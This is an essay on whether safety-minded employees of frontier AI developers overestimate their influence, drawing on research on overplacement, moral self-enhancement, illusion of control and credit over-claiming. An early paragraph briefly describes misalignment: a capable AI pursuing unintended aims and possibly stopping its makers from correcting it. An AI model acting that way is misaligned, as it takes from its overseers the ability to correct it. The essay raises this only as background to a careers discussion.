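# Overestimating one's own positive influence inside a risky organization

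## What does it mean to expect to make an AI developer safer from inside?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Unusually, many people in the industry believe its products could cause a catastrophe. In 2023 the heads of all three companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Several employees of these companies have since signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, wrote as he joined that the technology has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future.

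Developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and nobody can yet inspect a trained system and determine what it is aiming at. While a system is less capable than the people checking it, they can catch its mistakes and retrain it. A more capable system might pursue something its makers never intended, which researchers call misalignment, and might be able to stop them from correcting it. Deliberate misuse adds to the danger, as does competition, because each company has a reason to hurry as long as its rivals do.

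Some people who believe all this take the job anyway because they expect the company to be safer with them in it. They are predicting their own effect on a large organization, and they may be overestimating it.

### What an insider may hope to do

An insider here is anyone the company employs below its top leadership. Insiders can mean quite different things by "making the company safer."

Many hope to do safety research or engineering, such as finding ways to make models follow their makers' intentions, testing them for dangerous abilities, or protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. This can work even where leaders have little interest in safety. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagined a rushed developer that only claims to care about the risk but employs ten people who take it seriously. They have little influence, so they stick to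 measures that are easier for the company to tolerate than to fight over. He thought that ten thoughtful people could still reduce the danger substantially. Others who know large developers from the inside doubted it, because almost every useful measure makes somebody's work harder, even if only because the ten have to pester colleagues for information.

A more ambitious hope is to change the company's decisions, such as by getting it to postpone a release or abandon a training run. To do that, the insider has to persuade people who often have commercial reasons to refuse.

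Some insiders hope to be present to object or warn when it matters. They might do unremarkable work for years and justify all of it by the one moment when they speak up. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), describes a mild version, in which an employee becomes part of the organization's "conscience" and may complain internally, blow the whistle or resign. Its advisers add that in many cases this probably makes no difference, or backfires.

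Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A researcher can judge the value of her experiments correctly and still be quite wrong about her influence over launch dates.

A person's counterfactual influence is the difference between what the organization does with them in it and what it would have done without them. The comparison has to include whoever would have filled the post. If a tester finds a dangerous flaw in March that the next candidate on the hiring list would have found in April, her counterfactual influence is one month's earlier warning, however good her work was. A change of course is an altered decision about what the company builds, trains, releases, sells or promises. Good work can have plenty of counterfactual influence without changing any of these decisions.

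### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

"Overconfidence" covers several errors that people can make separately. Moore and Healy distinguished three of them in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), with the example of a student who takes a ten-question quiz.

Overestimation is judging one's own performance or effect to be greater than it is. A student overestimates if she thinks she got five answers right when she got three, and so does an insider who believes her objections changed five release decisions when they changed three.

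Overplacement is believing that one ranks higher relative to others than one does. A student overplaces herself if she thinks she came top when half the class beat her. A new hire does the same if he is sure he will resist the company's outlook better than most of his colleagues but turns out to be about as easily swayed as they are.

Overprecision is too much certainty about a belief. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, the ranges contain it less than half the time. An insider is overprecise if her 90% range for the number of decisions she will change is much too narrow, even if her central guess is modest.

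These errors need not travel together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own performance while believing, wrongly, that they did worse than others. On easy tasks both errors reverse. Their explanation requires no vanity. People have imperfect information about how they did and even worse information about everyone else, so they fall back partly on what they expected beforehand. In their model a person's estimate of her own score is

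*expected score = α × m + (1 − α) × y*

where *m* is the score she expected before starting, *y* is her rough impression of how it went, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the prior expectation.

Suppose an insider expects the company to adopt five of her ten proposals, and it adopts two. Her impression of how many were adopted is accurate on average but noisy, so she gives it a weight of 0.6 and her old expectation a weight of 0.4 (the weights here are made up). She estimates that the company adopted 3.2. She knows less about a typical colleague with the same record, so she gives the old expectation a weight of 0.7 and estimates 4.1. She therefore overestimates her own influence while believing she has less than her colleagues.

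So a modest insider can also overestimate her influence. Changing a company's course looks like a hard task, and on this model people tend to overestimate how well they did on hard tasks, provided they started out expecting to do better than they did. An insider who expected to have no influence would underestimate it instead. Unlike the student, who eventually sees her quiz score, an insider may never learn what the company would have done without her.

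A base rate could correct such a guess. It is how often an outcome has occurred among all comparable past cases, including failures. Those cases are called the reference class, and the base rate can shift a good deal depending on whether they include, for instance, all employees who objected to a product or only senior ones.

### The case for joining

Carlsmith's post on his move to Anthropic is a useful statement of the case because it also lays out the objections. He went to help write the document, called a "constitution" or "spec", that sets out how the company's model, Claude, should behave. He first objects that this work may matter less than it seems, because most of the danger from misalignment comes from systems that disobey their spec, and better wording does not help with those.

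He thinks the spec could matter for safety in several ways. A system that obeys subtly wrong instructions can still do terrible things, as in the story of King Midas. The spec's wording may also matter in the wide grey area between plain obedience and flagrant disobedience. Its content probably affects how well developers can train a model to follow it. Specs also bear on other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He would not be surprised if they mattered in ways he hasn't foreseen, and he thinks his background suits the work. Apart from the spec, he expects to learn a great deal from seeing frontier development up close after years of writing about it from a distance.

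Almost all of this falls under the hope of doing good safety work. The case is borderline because a spec shapes what the company trains, but Carlsmith's reasons do not depend on talking Anthropic out of anything it badly wants to do. In a footnote, he says he is wary of stories about impact that rely on the company taking good actions that would seriously hurt its commercial success.

He is not sure the job is the best use of his time. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, and he admits he is adding to that concentration. He also worries that his colleagues, salary and equity may shift his views for bad reasons. He negotiated the freedom to write without company approval about anything except his work there, and says he would see a failure to keep writing publicly as a strong reason to leave.

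He also thinks that no company, Anthropic included, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. His tentative view is that Anthropic does more good than harm, but he calls this "not a decisive crux", because what matters is whether *his* working there does good. He grants that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so joining a harmful company should make things worse. But particular work can do enough good to outweigh that. As examples, he cites safety researchers he knows who he thinks are right to work at companies he trusts less than Anthropic.

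Someone who thinks the company is harmful and joins to push against it needs a roughly correct estimate of their own effect. Accuracy matters less for someone who thinks the company is good for the world, because they can be wrong about their own importance and still be contributing to something worthwhile.

80,000 Hours's review of working at AI developers, which its advisers substantially rewrote in August 2024, concludes that "it's complicated". The advisers think some safety, security and policy roles at these companies are among the most valuable jobs available. A researcher inside one gets stronger models, more computing power and access to the people who would have to put a safety method into practice. The advisers recommend against most other roles, including scaling up models and sales, unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leadership, because those roles mainly speed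 up development.

80,000 Hours has become more cautious about influence. In 2023 it listed the chance to shape the lab's approach among the advantages of such a job. It has since dropped this from the list, and now says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a role, though it can be a bonus. It also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the job anyway. A company that offers someone a post probably expects better work from them than from the runner-up, so if the work is harmful, they may do more harm than the runner-up would.

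80,000 Hours is more encouraging to people already inside. In *What should you do next?* (2026), it told staff at frontier AI companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", and gave three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two concern people who left. Jade Leung is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. Their careers are good examples of what working inside can lead to, but weaker evidence that staying changes the company.

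Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was more guarded in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said it is very convenient to conclude that the most impactful job is also a famous and highly paid one, so people who reach that conclusion should question their motives. He wants them to have a concrete strategy and a reason it has to be carried out from inside the company. He thinks most people who disagree with a company's mission last only a couple of years there. But he would also find it frightening if no one who worries about safety worked at any of the top companies.

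### The case against, and the 20.01% reply

Opponents of such jobs advise nearly everyone against taking them. They argue that the companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that none of them is on track to make it safe. On this view, a safety researcher who refuses to work on capabilities has misunderstood the problem, because the company will use whatever she discovers to improve its products, and her presence helps it justify continuing. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. It was first used to make models behave as intended, but it also did much to make chatbots marketable.

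The opponents are especially doubtful that a newcomer could change decisions. The newcomer would have to win a position of influence in an organization already committed to speed, avoid absorbing its outlook, push it to act against its economic incentives, and then withstand the backlash long enough to make a difference. They think the safety-minded staff who left OpenAI already tried this and failed.

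They are more sympathetic to the hope of sounding an alarm, but see obstacles there too. Companies will probably restrict the most sensitive information to senior people. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, which is a reason to wait, perhaps for too long. And there may never be a moment that alarms politicians as much as it alarms researchers.

One objection is that this sets the bar far too high. Suppose there is a 20% chance that frontier developers will build a superintelligence that does what people want. If one person joined a developer and raised that chance to 20.01%, it would be an extraordinary achievement for a single career. On this view, a new hire shouldn't have to improve the odds substantially.

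The reply is right about the stakes, since 0.01 percentage points is one chance in ten thousand, and few careers offer a comparable chance of affecting whether humanity survives.

But the figure is an assumption. Nobody has measured how much one hire changes such odds, and we can't infer it from a 20% starting chance. The effect could be a hundredth of a percentage point, a millionth, or negative. Adding the claims up gives a rough check. If a thousand safety-minded employees each added 0.01 percentage points, together they would have raised the odds by ten points, from 20% to 30%. Anyone who finds that total implausible should expect less from the average one of these employees.

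Opponents reply that the same person may also help the company move faster, leaving less time for everyone working on safety elsewhere, and that even a tiny loss there is enough to cancel a tiny gain. Defenders answer that the speed-up from one safety researcher is small compared with the benefit. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that much of this disagreement depends on how likely people think catastrophe is. People who think alignment research has little hope want an indefinite pause and see work at the companies as useless or worse, while those who think humanity will probably avoid catastrophe, and want to improve the chances, are much keener on such work.

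### What an overestimate would show

Evidence that insiders overestimate their influence would not settle this dispute. Someone who expects to move the odds by 0.01 points but actually moves them by a tenth of that is badly wrong about her influence, yet the job may still be the best one open to her. Overestimating is most dangerous when the work also does harm, because a benefit that seemed to comfortably outweigh the harm may no longer do so once she corrects her estimate.

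It also matters which kind of influence she overestimated. A researcher who joined to run experiments loses little when she learns that she cannot delay a product launch. But someone who took a job speeding up development to have a say in such decisions loses most of her reason for being there.

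## Do people rate themselves above their colleagues?

To judge her counterfactual influence, an insider has to compare herself with whoever would otherwise hold her job. She rarely knows who that is, so she has to imagine an ordinary colleague. Most people who make this sort of comparison rate themselves higher, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect.

Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, recount two well-known examples. 94% of faculty members surveyed at the University of Nebraska rated themselves above-average teachers. Of about a million students who took the SAT, an American university entrance exam, 70% thought they were above average at leadership and 85% at getting along with others. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022), a review of research on how workers misjudge themselves, reports that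 most managers think they do above-average work.

### How researchers measure the effect

Most studies use one of two methods. In a direct comparison, people answer a question such as "How honest are you compared with the average student?" on a single scale from "much less" to "much more". If the average answer is above the middle of the scale, the group as a whole rates itself above average. In an indirect comparison, people rate themselves and the average student separately, and the researchers subtract one rating from the other.

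A few studies instead ask people to guess their percentile, the share of others they outrank. This is the best measure because no more than half of a group can be above the median, while most of a group can be above the mean. For example, if nine employees never leak a secret and a tenth leaks ten, the mean is one leak per person, and nine of the ten leak less than that.

Zell and colleagues pooled 291 separate samples from 124 published articles, covering more than 950,000 people. Five samples supplied about 920,000 of those people, but the result was much the same without them. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above their peers (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.84), which is about twice as large as a typical effect in social psychology. If the differences between people's ratings of themselves and of their peers follow a bell curve, about 78% of people rated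 themselves higher.

The size of the effect depends on the method used to measure it. Direct comparisons gave an effect of 0.91, indirect comparisons 0.70 and percentile guesses 0.62. Direct comparisons may exaggerate the effect because they lead people to think about their own honesty and hardly consider anyone else's.

People's tendency to rate themselves above others was stronger for personality traits (an effect of 0.89) than for abilities (0.51), probably because it is harder to check whether someone is considerate than whether she can do algebra. The effect was also larger for good qualities than for bad ones. In studies that tested both groups, people of European descent showed a much larger effect than East Asians, but the two groups did not differ in the three studies that looked at traits such as loyalty and cooperativeness. The effect shrinks with age, from a predicted 0.88 at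 age 20 to 0.66 at 45. It did not differ between men and women or between students and non-students.

Journals may have published striking results and rejected dull ones, which would make the effect look larger than it is. Zell and colleagues found some lopsidedness in the published results, but it disappeared when they removed the five huge samples. They then recalculated the effects under different assumptions about how strongly journals had favoured positive results. A mild correction lowered the overall effect from 0.78 to 0.72. The most severe lowered it to 0.50, and lowered the effect for percentile guesses from 0.62 to 0.21 and the effect for abilities from 0.51 to 0.09. So the general tendency is probably real, but the evidence about abilities is weaker.

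People seem to believe their ratings. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which participants bet money that they would outscore others, and in which paying people for accuracy did not stop them from overrating themselves. People who think they are good at something also tend to be somewhat better at it, even though most of them rate themselves too highly. Across 22 earlier meta-analyses, self-rated ability had a correlation of 0.29 with measured performance.

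### Moral traits

Many insiders expect to make a difference because they think they are more conscientious than the person who would replace them. People overrate themselves most in this kind of comparison.

Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, asked online participants to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, ten each for morality, agency (competence and drive) and sociability. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave themselves a mean of 6.1 for trustworthiness and the average person 4.3.

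Part of such a gap can be reasonable, since people know less about strangers than about themselves, and a cautious guess about a stranger should be nearer the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay calculated how large the gap would be if caution were the only cause.

They looked at how steeply the ratings rose as a trait became more desirable. For moral traits, each extra point of desirability added 0.76 points to people's ratings of themselves and 0.21 to their ratings of the average person. Next they measured how closely each person's self-ratings matched everybody else's. For morality the match was 0.85, which is high, because nearly everyone claims to be honest and fair. Someone who reasoned sensibly from herself to others would therefore scale her self-ratings down only a little, multiplying the slope by 0.85. Working backwards, a person whose ratings of others have a slope of 0.21 should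 have a slope for herself of

*0.21 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.25*

The real figure was 0.76, so caution explained less than a tenth of the gap. Tappin and McKay called the rest irrational. The irrational share was about 86% for agency, while caution explained the whole gap for sociability. By this measure, 90% of the 270 participants in the main analysis inflated their moral qualities, compared with 81% for agency and 50% for sociability.

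The calculation uses people's descriptions of themselves as the best guide to what the average person is like. It can therefore show that people apply a double standard, but not whether they are too generous to themselves or too harsh on everyone else. Either mistake makes an insider's replacement look worse to her by comparison.

For *Bounded research ethicality* (2024), Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög invited every researcher and doctoral student at Sweden's state-funded universities to take a survey, and 11,050, about a third, replied. Respondents read eight rules of good research practice, such as reporting methods openly and declaring commercial interests, and said how well they followed them compared with other researchers in their field. About 44% said they followed the rules more than others did, 55% said about as much, and fewer than 1% said less. The average answer was above the midpoint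 in every broad field, most clearly in medicine.

About 29% of respondents also thought their own field followed the rules better than other fields, and only 8% thought it did worse. The survey covered only universities, but staff at an AI developer could easily make the same judgment about their company and its rivals.

People even think they are less biased than others. In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) list this "bias blind spot" as a form of the better-than-average effect and credit it to Pronin and colleagues (2002). It may be why warnings do so little good, because someone can read about the effect, agree that it is very common, and assume that she is an exception. An insider with a large blind spot would expect the things Carlsmith worried about, such as salary and equity, to sway her colleagues more than they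 sway her.

It is less clear whether feeling morally superior changes how people behave. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* reviews conflicting results. In one study, feeling morally superior had no bearing on how people treated others in games about trust and money. In another, people behaved better just after criticizing somebody else.

### Can most people reasonably think they are above average?

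The economists Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue in *Overconfidence?* that much of this research does not show what it seems to. They imagine a large population of drivers, of whom a third have low skill, a third medium and a third high. In any one period, a low-skilled driver has a 4/5 chance of causing an accident, a medium-skilled driver has a 2/5 chance, and a high-skilled driver has no chance. At first, no driver knows her own skill level.

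After one period, 3/5 of the drivers have not caused an accident. Each of them can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to work out the chance that she is highly skilled:

*(1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1/5) = 5/9*

So 60% of the drivers think they are more likely than not to be in the top third, and their reasoning is sound. The 40% who caused an accident know they are not. The average probability across all drivers is 3/5 × 5/9 + 2/5 × 0 = 1/3, as it should be.

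A ranking doesn't show how sure people are of it. A driver who puts herself in the top third may be certain she belongs there, or may think it only slightly more likely than not. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, conclude that data in which most people rank themselves above average cannot, on their own, show overconfidence. They consider such rankings poor evidence either way, and do not claim that people judge themselves accurately.

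This makes the Nebraska professors and the SAT students much weaker evidence. But there is still a limit to how many rational people can rank themselves highly, because their probabilities have to average out to the truth. If "I am in the top 30%" means "there is at least an even chance that I am", then at most 60% of people can rationally say it, since 60% × 0.5 = 30%.

Koppel and colleagues repeated a 1981 study by Svenson in which most drivers rated themselves safer and more skilful than the median driver. Their figures allow a rough test. Of the 413 Americans who rated their safety on a scale like Svenson's, about 71% put themselves among the safest 30% of drivers in their state, well above the limit of 60%. For driving skill, the figure was about 61%, which is too close to the limit to mean much.

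Even the safety result depends on what people meant by their answers. If they were naming the one group they thought they were most likely to be in, the limit would be much looser. They may also have had different ideas of safe driving, so a slow driver who values caution and a fast one who values quick reactions could each be right by her own standard.

Better evidence comes from experiments that account for the objection. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, ran two such experiments with easy quizzes. Participants ranked themselves higher than a rational population that understood the quizzes well could have. So the objection does not fully explain overplacement, at least on easy tasks.

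The moral double standard also holds up fairly well, because Tappin and McKay had already excluded the part of the gap that reasonable caution could explain. The Swedish survey is more doubtful, and Lindkvist and colleagues accept that Benoît and Dubra's argument makes it hard to interpret. Still, 40% of the drivers in the example know they are probably worse than average, while almost none of the researchers thought so of themselves. The researchers' ratings could be rational only if a few researchers behave far worse than everyone else and know it, and some of those few may be among the two-thirds who did not reply.

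### Hard tasks

On hard tasks, people often rate themselves below others instead. Kruger showed this in 1999 by asking 37 students at Cornell University to rank themselves among their classmates on eight abilities. *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman, 2022) repeated the study online. In the table, 50 means exactly average.

| Ability | Kruger, average percentile | Korbmacher and colleagues, average percentile |
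|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 59 | 71 |
| Driving | 65 | 65 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64 | 61 |
| Saving money | 62 | 63 |
| Telling jokes | 47 | 52 |
| Playing chess | 28 | 41 |
| Juggling | 27 | 32 |
| Programming | 25 | 41 |

Kruger proposed that people start from their own skill and forget to adjust for everyone else's. A student who drives well concludes that she drives better than most people, forgetting that most people drive well. If she can't juggle, she concludes that she is worse at it than most, though most people can't juggle either. The data from both studies fit this explanation. For nearly every ability, people's rankings of themselves closely followed their opinion of their own skill and hardly followed their opinion of other people's skill at all.

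Korbmacher and colleagues also gave other participants easier or harder versions of the same tasks. People ranked themselves at the 66th percentile for driving an automatic car in their own country, but at the 41st for driving a manual car abroad on the other side of the road. But they ranked themselves about equally high at saving 3% of their income and at saving 20%.

In one analysis of the original tasks, difficulty did not help predict how people ranked themselves once the model included how skilled they felt. This roughly fits Kruger's account, in which a hard task lowers people's rankings of themselves by making them feel unskilled.

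Zell and colleagues found the same reversal when they pooled seven samples that had tested both easy and hard abilities. People rated themselves 1.10 standard deviations above their peers on the easy abilities and 0.52 below them on the hard ones.

### Comparing oneself with a replacement

Someone who thinks she will do more good in a job than her replacement would is making at least two comparisons. She may expect to be more careful and honest, and better at changing what the company does. Being kind and careful feels easy to most people, but changing the course of a large company feels hard, and few people have done it.

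She probably overestimates how well her character compares with that of the person who would replace her. Carefulness and integrity are desirable but vague traits, and she can hardly judge them in someone she has never met. The pooled studies compared people with an average peer and excluded comparisons with one particular person, so they do not quite match her situation. But Zell and colleagues note that people also tend to think themselves superior to specific individuals. Korbmacher and colleagues cite earlier work in which the bias was strongest when the other person was an abstraction, as an unknown replacement usually is.

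The runner-up for a safety job may well have applied for the same reasons as the insider, and may think just as highly of her own motives. By Tappin and McKay's logic, the insider should treat her own good intentions as evidence about the other applicants' intentions.

A new employee may have some real grounds for ranking herself above the runner-up for her job. The offer makes it reasonable to think she is better at whatever the interviews tested. But if they tested programming and research, the offer is little evidence of which of the two would be harder to corrupt.

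The hard-task results suggest that an employee might rank herself too low among her colleagues at changing the company. She could still overestimate her effect. The insider in the earlier example credited herself with 3.2 adopted proposals and a colleague with 4.1, when the true figure for each was two. Suppose the colleague would have had the insider's job if she hadn't taken it. The company would have adopted two proposals either way, so her counterfactual influence, measured in adopted proposals, is zero. If she subtracts her estimate for the colleague from her estimate for herself, she gets −0.9 and thinks the company would have done slightly better without her. If she doesn't subtract, she overestimates her counterfactual influence by 3.2 proposals.

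Forgetting to subtract is probably the more common mistake, because people pay little attention to others' abilities when they rank themselves. This is a guess, since neither Kruger nor Korbmacher and colleagues asked about jobs. People also tend to overclaim their share of group work, which would raise her estimate further.

Research on chief executives gives some support to the idea that people overestimate their effect on large companies. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* cites several studies in which chief executives of large American companies overestimated their ability to raise the share price, and so held on to their stock options for too long. These executives have far more power than an ordinary insider, and may be unusually confident to begin with. But the review also cites a study in which truck drivers persistently overestimated how many miles they drove each week, even though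 they could check the distance on the dashboard.

An insider who is sure that she cares more than the next candidate would may easily conclude that she will also achieve more, but caring more makes no difference until it changes something the company does. The same confusion can keep her in a job she has come to think is harmful. She expects someone less scrupulous to replace her, mainly because she has a low opinion of a person she has never met, and so she stays.

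## Do people overrate their control over events?

An insider who hopes to change her company's decisions has to judge how much her actions affect them. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this judgment since the 1970s, mostly with lotteries, dice and buttons. Their best-known finding is the illusion of control, in which people overestimate how much their actions affect an outcome. Some of the classic evidence for this illusion has since failed to hold up, and people who have a lot of control seem to underestimate it.

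### Langer's lottery

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer sold office workers $1 lottery tickets, which were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven workers picked their own card, and 26 others were handed one. Just before the draw, Langer offered to buy the tickets back and let each owner name a price. The workers who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96, even though every ticket had the same chance of winning.

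In another experiment, some participants learned the three numbers on their ticket over several days, while others learned all three at once. Langer then offered to swap everyone's ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept the worse ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

Langer thought people confuse chance with skill. Choice, familiarity, personal involvement and competition usually go with skill, so when a game of chance has these features, people act as if skill could help them win. She and her colleague Roth added that a run of early wins can have the same effect. In *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated the early-wins experiment online and found the effect again, though smaller.

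A job at an AI developer has all of these features. The insider chose the company, knows its products well, works hard on them and competes with other firms. If the first two changes she proposes go through, she may conclude that she is good at changing the company when she was just lucky in her timing.

Suzanne Thompson and colleagues argued in 1998 that cues of skill could not explain all the results. They proposed that people use a shortcut, the "control heuristic", and feel in control of an outcome if they wanted it and can see a link between it and their actions. The shortcut usually works, but it fails when the outcome would have happened anyway. Suppose an insider writes a memo urging the company to postpone a launch, and three weeks later it does. She wanted the delay and can see how her memo might have caused it, but the real cause may have been a shortage of computing power that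 nobody mentioned to her.

To measure her control properly, she would have to compare two probabilities:

*control = P(delay if she objects) − P(delay if she does not object)*

If an employee objects to ten launches and the company delays six of them, the probability of a delay when she objects looks like 60%. But if the company also delays 60% of the launches she doesn't object to, her control is zero. If she objects to every launch, she has no other launches to compare against. Clark and Wohl cite research in which people were most prone to see a nonexistent link between their actions and outcomes when they acted often and good outcomes were common. Both conditions apply to a conscientious employee who objects to everything at a company whose launches are often delayed.

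### Does choosing create the illusion?

Langer's lottery is weaker evidence than it looks, because she measured what people did with their tickets, not how likely they thought they were to win. A worker who picked a card with his favourite player on it may have liked it more, or dreaded how he would feel if he sold it and it won. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, raised both possibilities and ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, registering their plans in advance so that they could not pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

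In the first experiment, participants either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated how likely they felt they were to win on a scale from 1 to 9. The averages were 5.49 for those who chose and 5.45 for those who did not. In another, participants could bet part of a 50-cent bonus on their number, and both groups bet 21 cents. When some numbers truly had better odds than others, people who could choose bet 25 cents, compared with 20 cents for those who could not, so the bets were sensitive enough to show a real difference.

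In four later experiments, people did seem more optimistic if they had chosen. In one, a prize was in one of three boxes. People who chose a box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, while people who received a box at random gave theirs 32.1%. But some participants seem to have had a favourite box from the start. Somebody who thinks the middle box is lucky will take it if she can choose and report high odds, but she probably won't get it if the boxes are assigned at random. When Klusowski and colleagues also asked for estimates before anyone had a box, choosing did not raise the odds people gave to their favourite.

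*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. About 22% of those who chose a box thought the odds were unequal, as did about 22% of those given one at random and 21% of those who answered beforehand. Superstitious people and those with more symptoms of problem gambling were more likely to think the odds were unequal.

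Clark and Wohl describe an earlier Canadian team, led by Robert Ladouceur, that struggled to reproduce Langer's effects with coins and dice. In *Click'n'Roll* (2016), Filippin and Crosetto found no illusion of control and noted that economists' experiments generally give it little or no support. Two reviews that pooled the psychological experiments, by Presson and Benassi (1996) and Stefan and David (2013), did find an illusion on average, but both predate the large preregistered studies.

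Clark and Wohl doubt that the newer results refute Langer's theory. Gamblers pick their children's birthdays because they already believe those numbers are special, and choice is only one of several things that can contribute to such a belief. Klusowski and colleagues tested only choice, and they accept that involvement, familiarity or competition might still create an illusion of control.

Their point about favourite boxes also applies to jobs. People who join an AI developer to change it probably already believed that someone like them could. If a survey found that these employees had an unusually high opinion of their own influence, that would not show that working there had inflated it, because the belief may have led them to the job. The belief could be wrong either way.

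### Traders in London

The best-known workplace study, *Trading on illusions* (Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues, 2003), tested 107 financial traders from four organizations. Each trader watched a line move across a screen like a share price and tried to raise it by pressing three keys. The researchers said that the line moved partly at random but that the keys might have some effect, when in fact they had none. The traders then rated how successful they had been, and a higher rating meant a stronger illusion of control.

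Traders with a stronger illusion of control got worse ratings from their managers and earned less. BusinessLIVE's *The illusion of control relates both to delusions and insights* (2017) lists noise, stress and competition among the reasons Fenton-O'Creevy has suggested for traders' vulnerability. Markets are "noisy" in that prices move for many reasons at once, so a trader can seldom tell whether a profit came from her judgment or from luck.

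An insider at an AI developer also faces a lot of noise, and she gets less feedback than traders, who at least see how much they earned.

The study has limits as a guide to insiders. It compared traders with one another, so it does not measure how much a typical trader overrates his control at work. It also cannot show that the illusion caused the poor results, because weak traders may just be worse at reading a noisy chart. Since the keys did nothing, traders could err only by overestimating their control.

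### People with a lot of control

That last limitation affects most of the older research. People who have no control over a lottery can only err by overestimating their control, so any mistake they make will look like an illusion of control. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore tested people who did have some control and found that those with a great deal of it underestimated it.

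Collins (2016), in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes one experiment in which participants clicked a mouse and judged how much their clicks controlled the colour of the screen. Participants whose clicks worked 0% or 15% of the time overestimated their control, while those whose clicks worked 85% of the time underestimated it. Only participants whose clicks always worked judged their control correctly.

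Gino and colleagues concluded that people simply make imperfect estimates of their control. This resembles Moore and Healy's explanation for misjudged quiz scores. The table applies the same model to control, using the made-up weights from the example of the ten proposals, 60% for what a person observes and 40% for what she expected.

| Actual control | Estimate if she expected 50% | Estimate if she expected 80% |
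|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 32% |
| 15% | 29% | 41% |
| 85% | 71% | 83% |
| 100% | 80% | 92% |

The model reproduces the main pattern but not the accurate judgments at 100%, which perhaps occur because people notice when a button works every time. In the model, people overestimate their control when it is below the level they expected and underestimate it when it is above. A person who expected 80% control therefore overestimates across a wider range than one who expected 50%. So an insider who joins with high hopes would overrate her influence in more situations than a colleague who joined for the salary.

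I would be careful with these experiments because Francesca Gino, who worked on them, later faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work, Don Moore wrote in 2024 that Gino had handled all the data files for this paper and that he had never had the raw data. He also reported that a new, preregistered run of the second of its three experiments largely reproduced the original results. That makes the finding fairly credible, though I would put less weight on the other two experiments until someone repeats them.

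### Asking other people for things

With colleagues, unlike with a screen, people seem to underrate their influence, at least for small requests. Vanessa Bohns, a psychologist at Cornell University, has run many experiments in which participants ask strangers for a favour, such as filling in a questionnaire. Beforehand, participants guess how many people they will have to ask before enough of them agree. They usually guess too high, because more people say yes than they expect. Bohns argues that the person asking thinks about how much trouble the favour is and forgets how awkward it is to refuse someone face to face.

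Bohns's work suggests that an insider may underestimate how likely a colleague is to agree to run one more test or share some results. The ten people in Shlegeris's imagined company would depend on favours like these.

It is much weaker evidence of how a chief executive would respond to a request to give up a profitable launch. Refusing a stranger's questionnaire is awkward and saves only a few minutes, but an executive who refuses to delay a launch may save the company a great deal of money. Executives also turn down requests as part of their job, and presumably get used to it.

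### Claiming too much of the credit

People also misjudge their influence after the fact, when they divide up the credit for a group's work. Ross and Sicoly drew attention to this in 1979. When each member of a group estimates her own share of the work, the estimates often add up to more than 100%.

In *Many hands make overlooked work* (2016), Schroeder, Caruso and Epley attribute this "over-claiming" partly to people's focus on their own contributions. They predicted that larger groups would over-claim more, because each member has more colleagues to overlook, and found that they did. In some teams of eight or more, members' claimed shares added up to more than 140%, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #40*.

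A team of ten shows how a small oversight adds up. Suppose all ten do the same amount of work, so that each fairly deserves 10% of the credit. Each remembers all of her own work but only 68% of what each colleague did. (The 68% is invented to match the 140% total.) She will then claim

*1 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 14%*

and the ten claims will add up to about 140%. In a team of two with the same memories, each would claim 1 ÷ 1.68, or about 60%, for a total of only 119%. Nobody in the larger team has a worse memory or a bigger ego, but each of them has overlooked the work of nine people instead of one.

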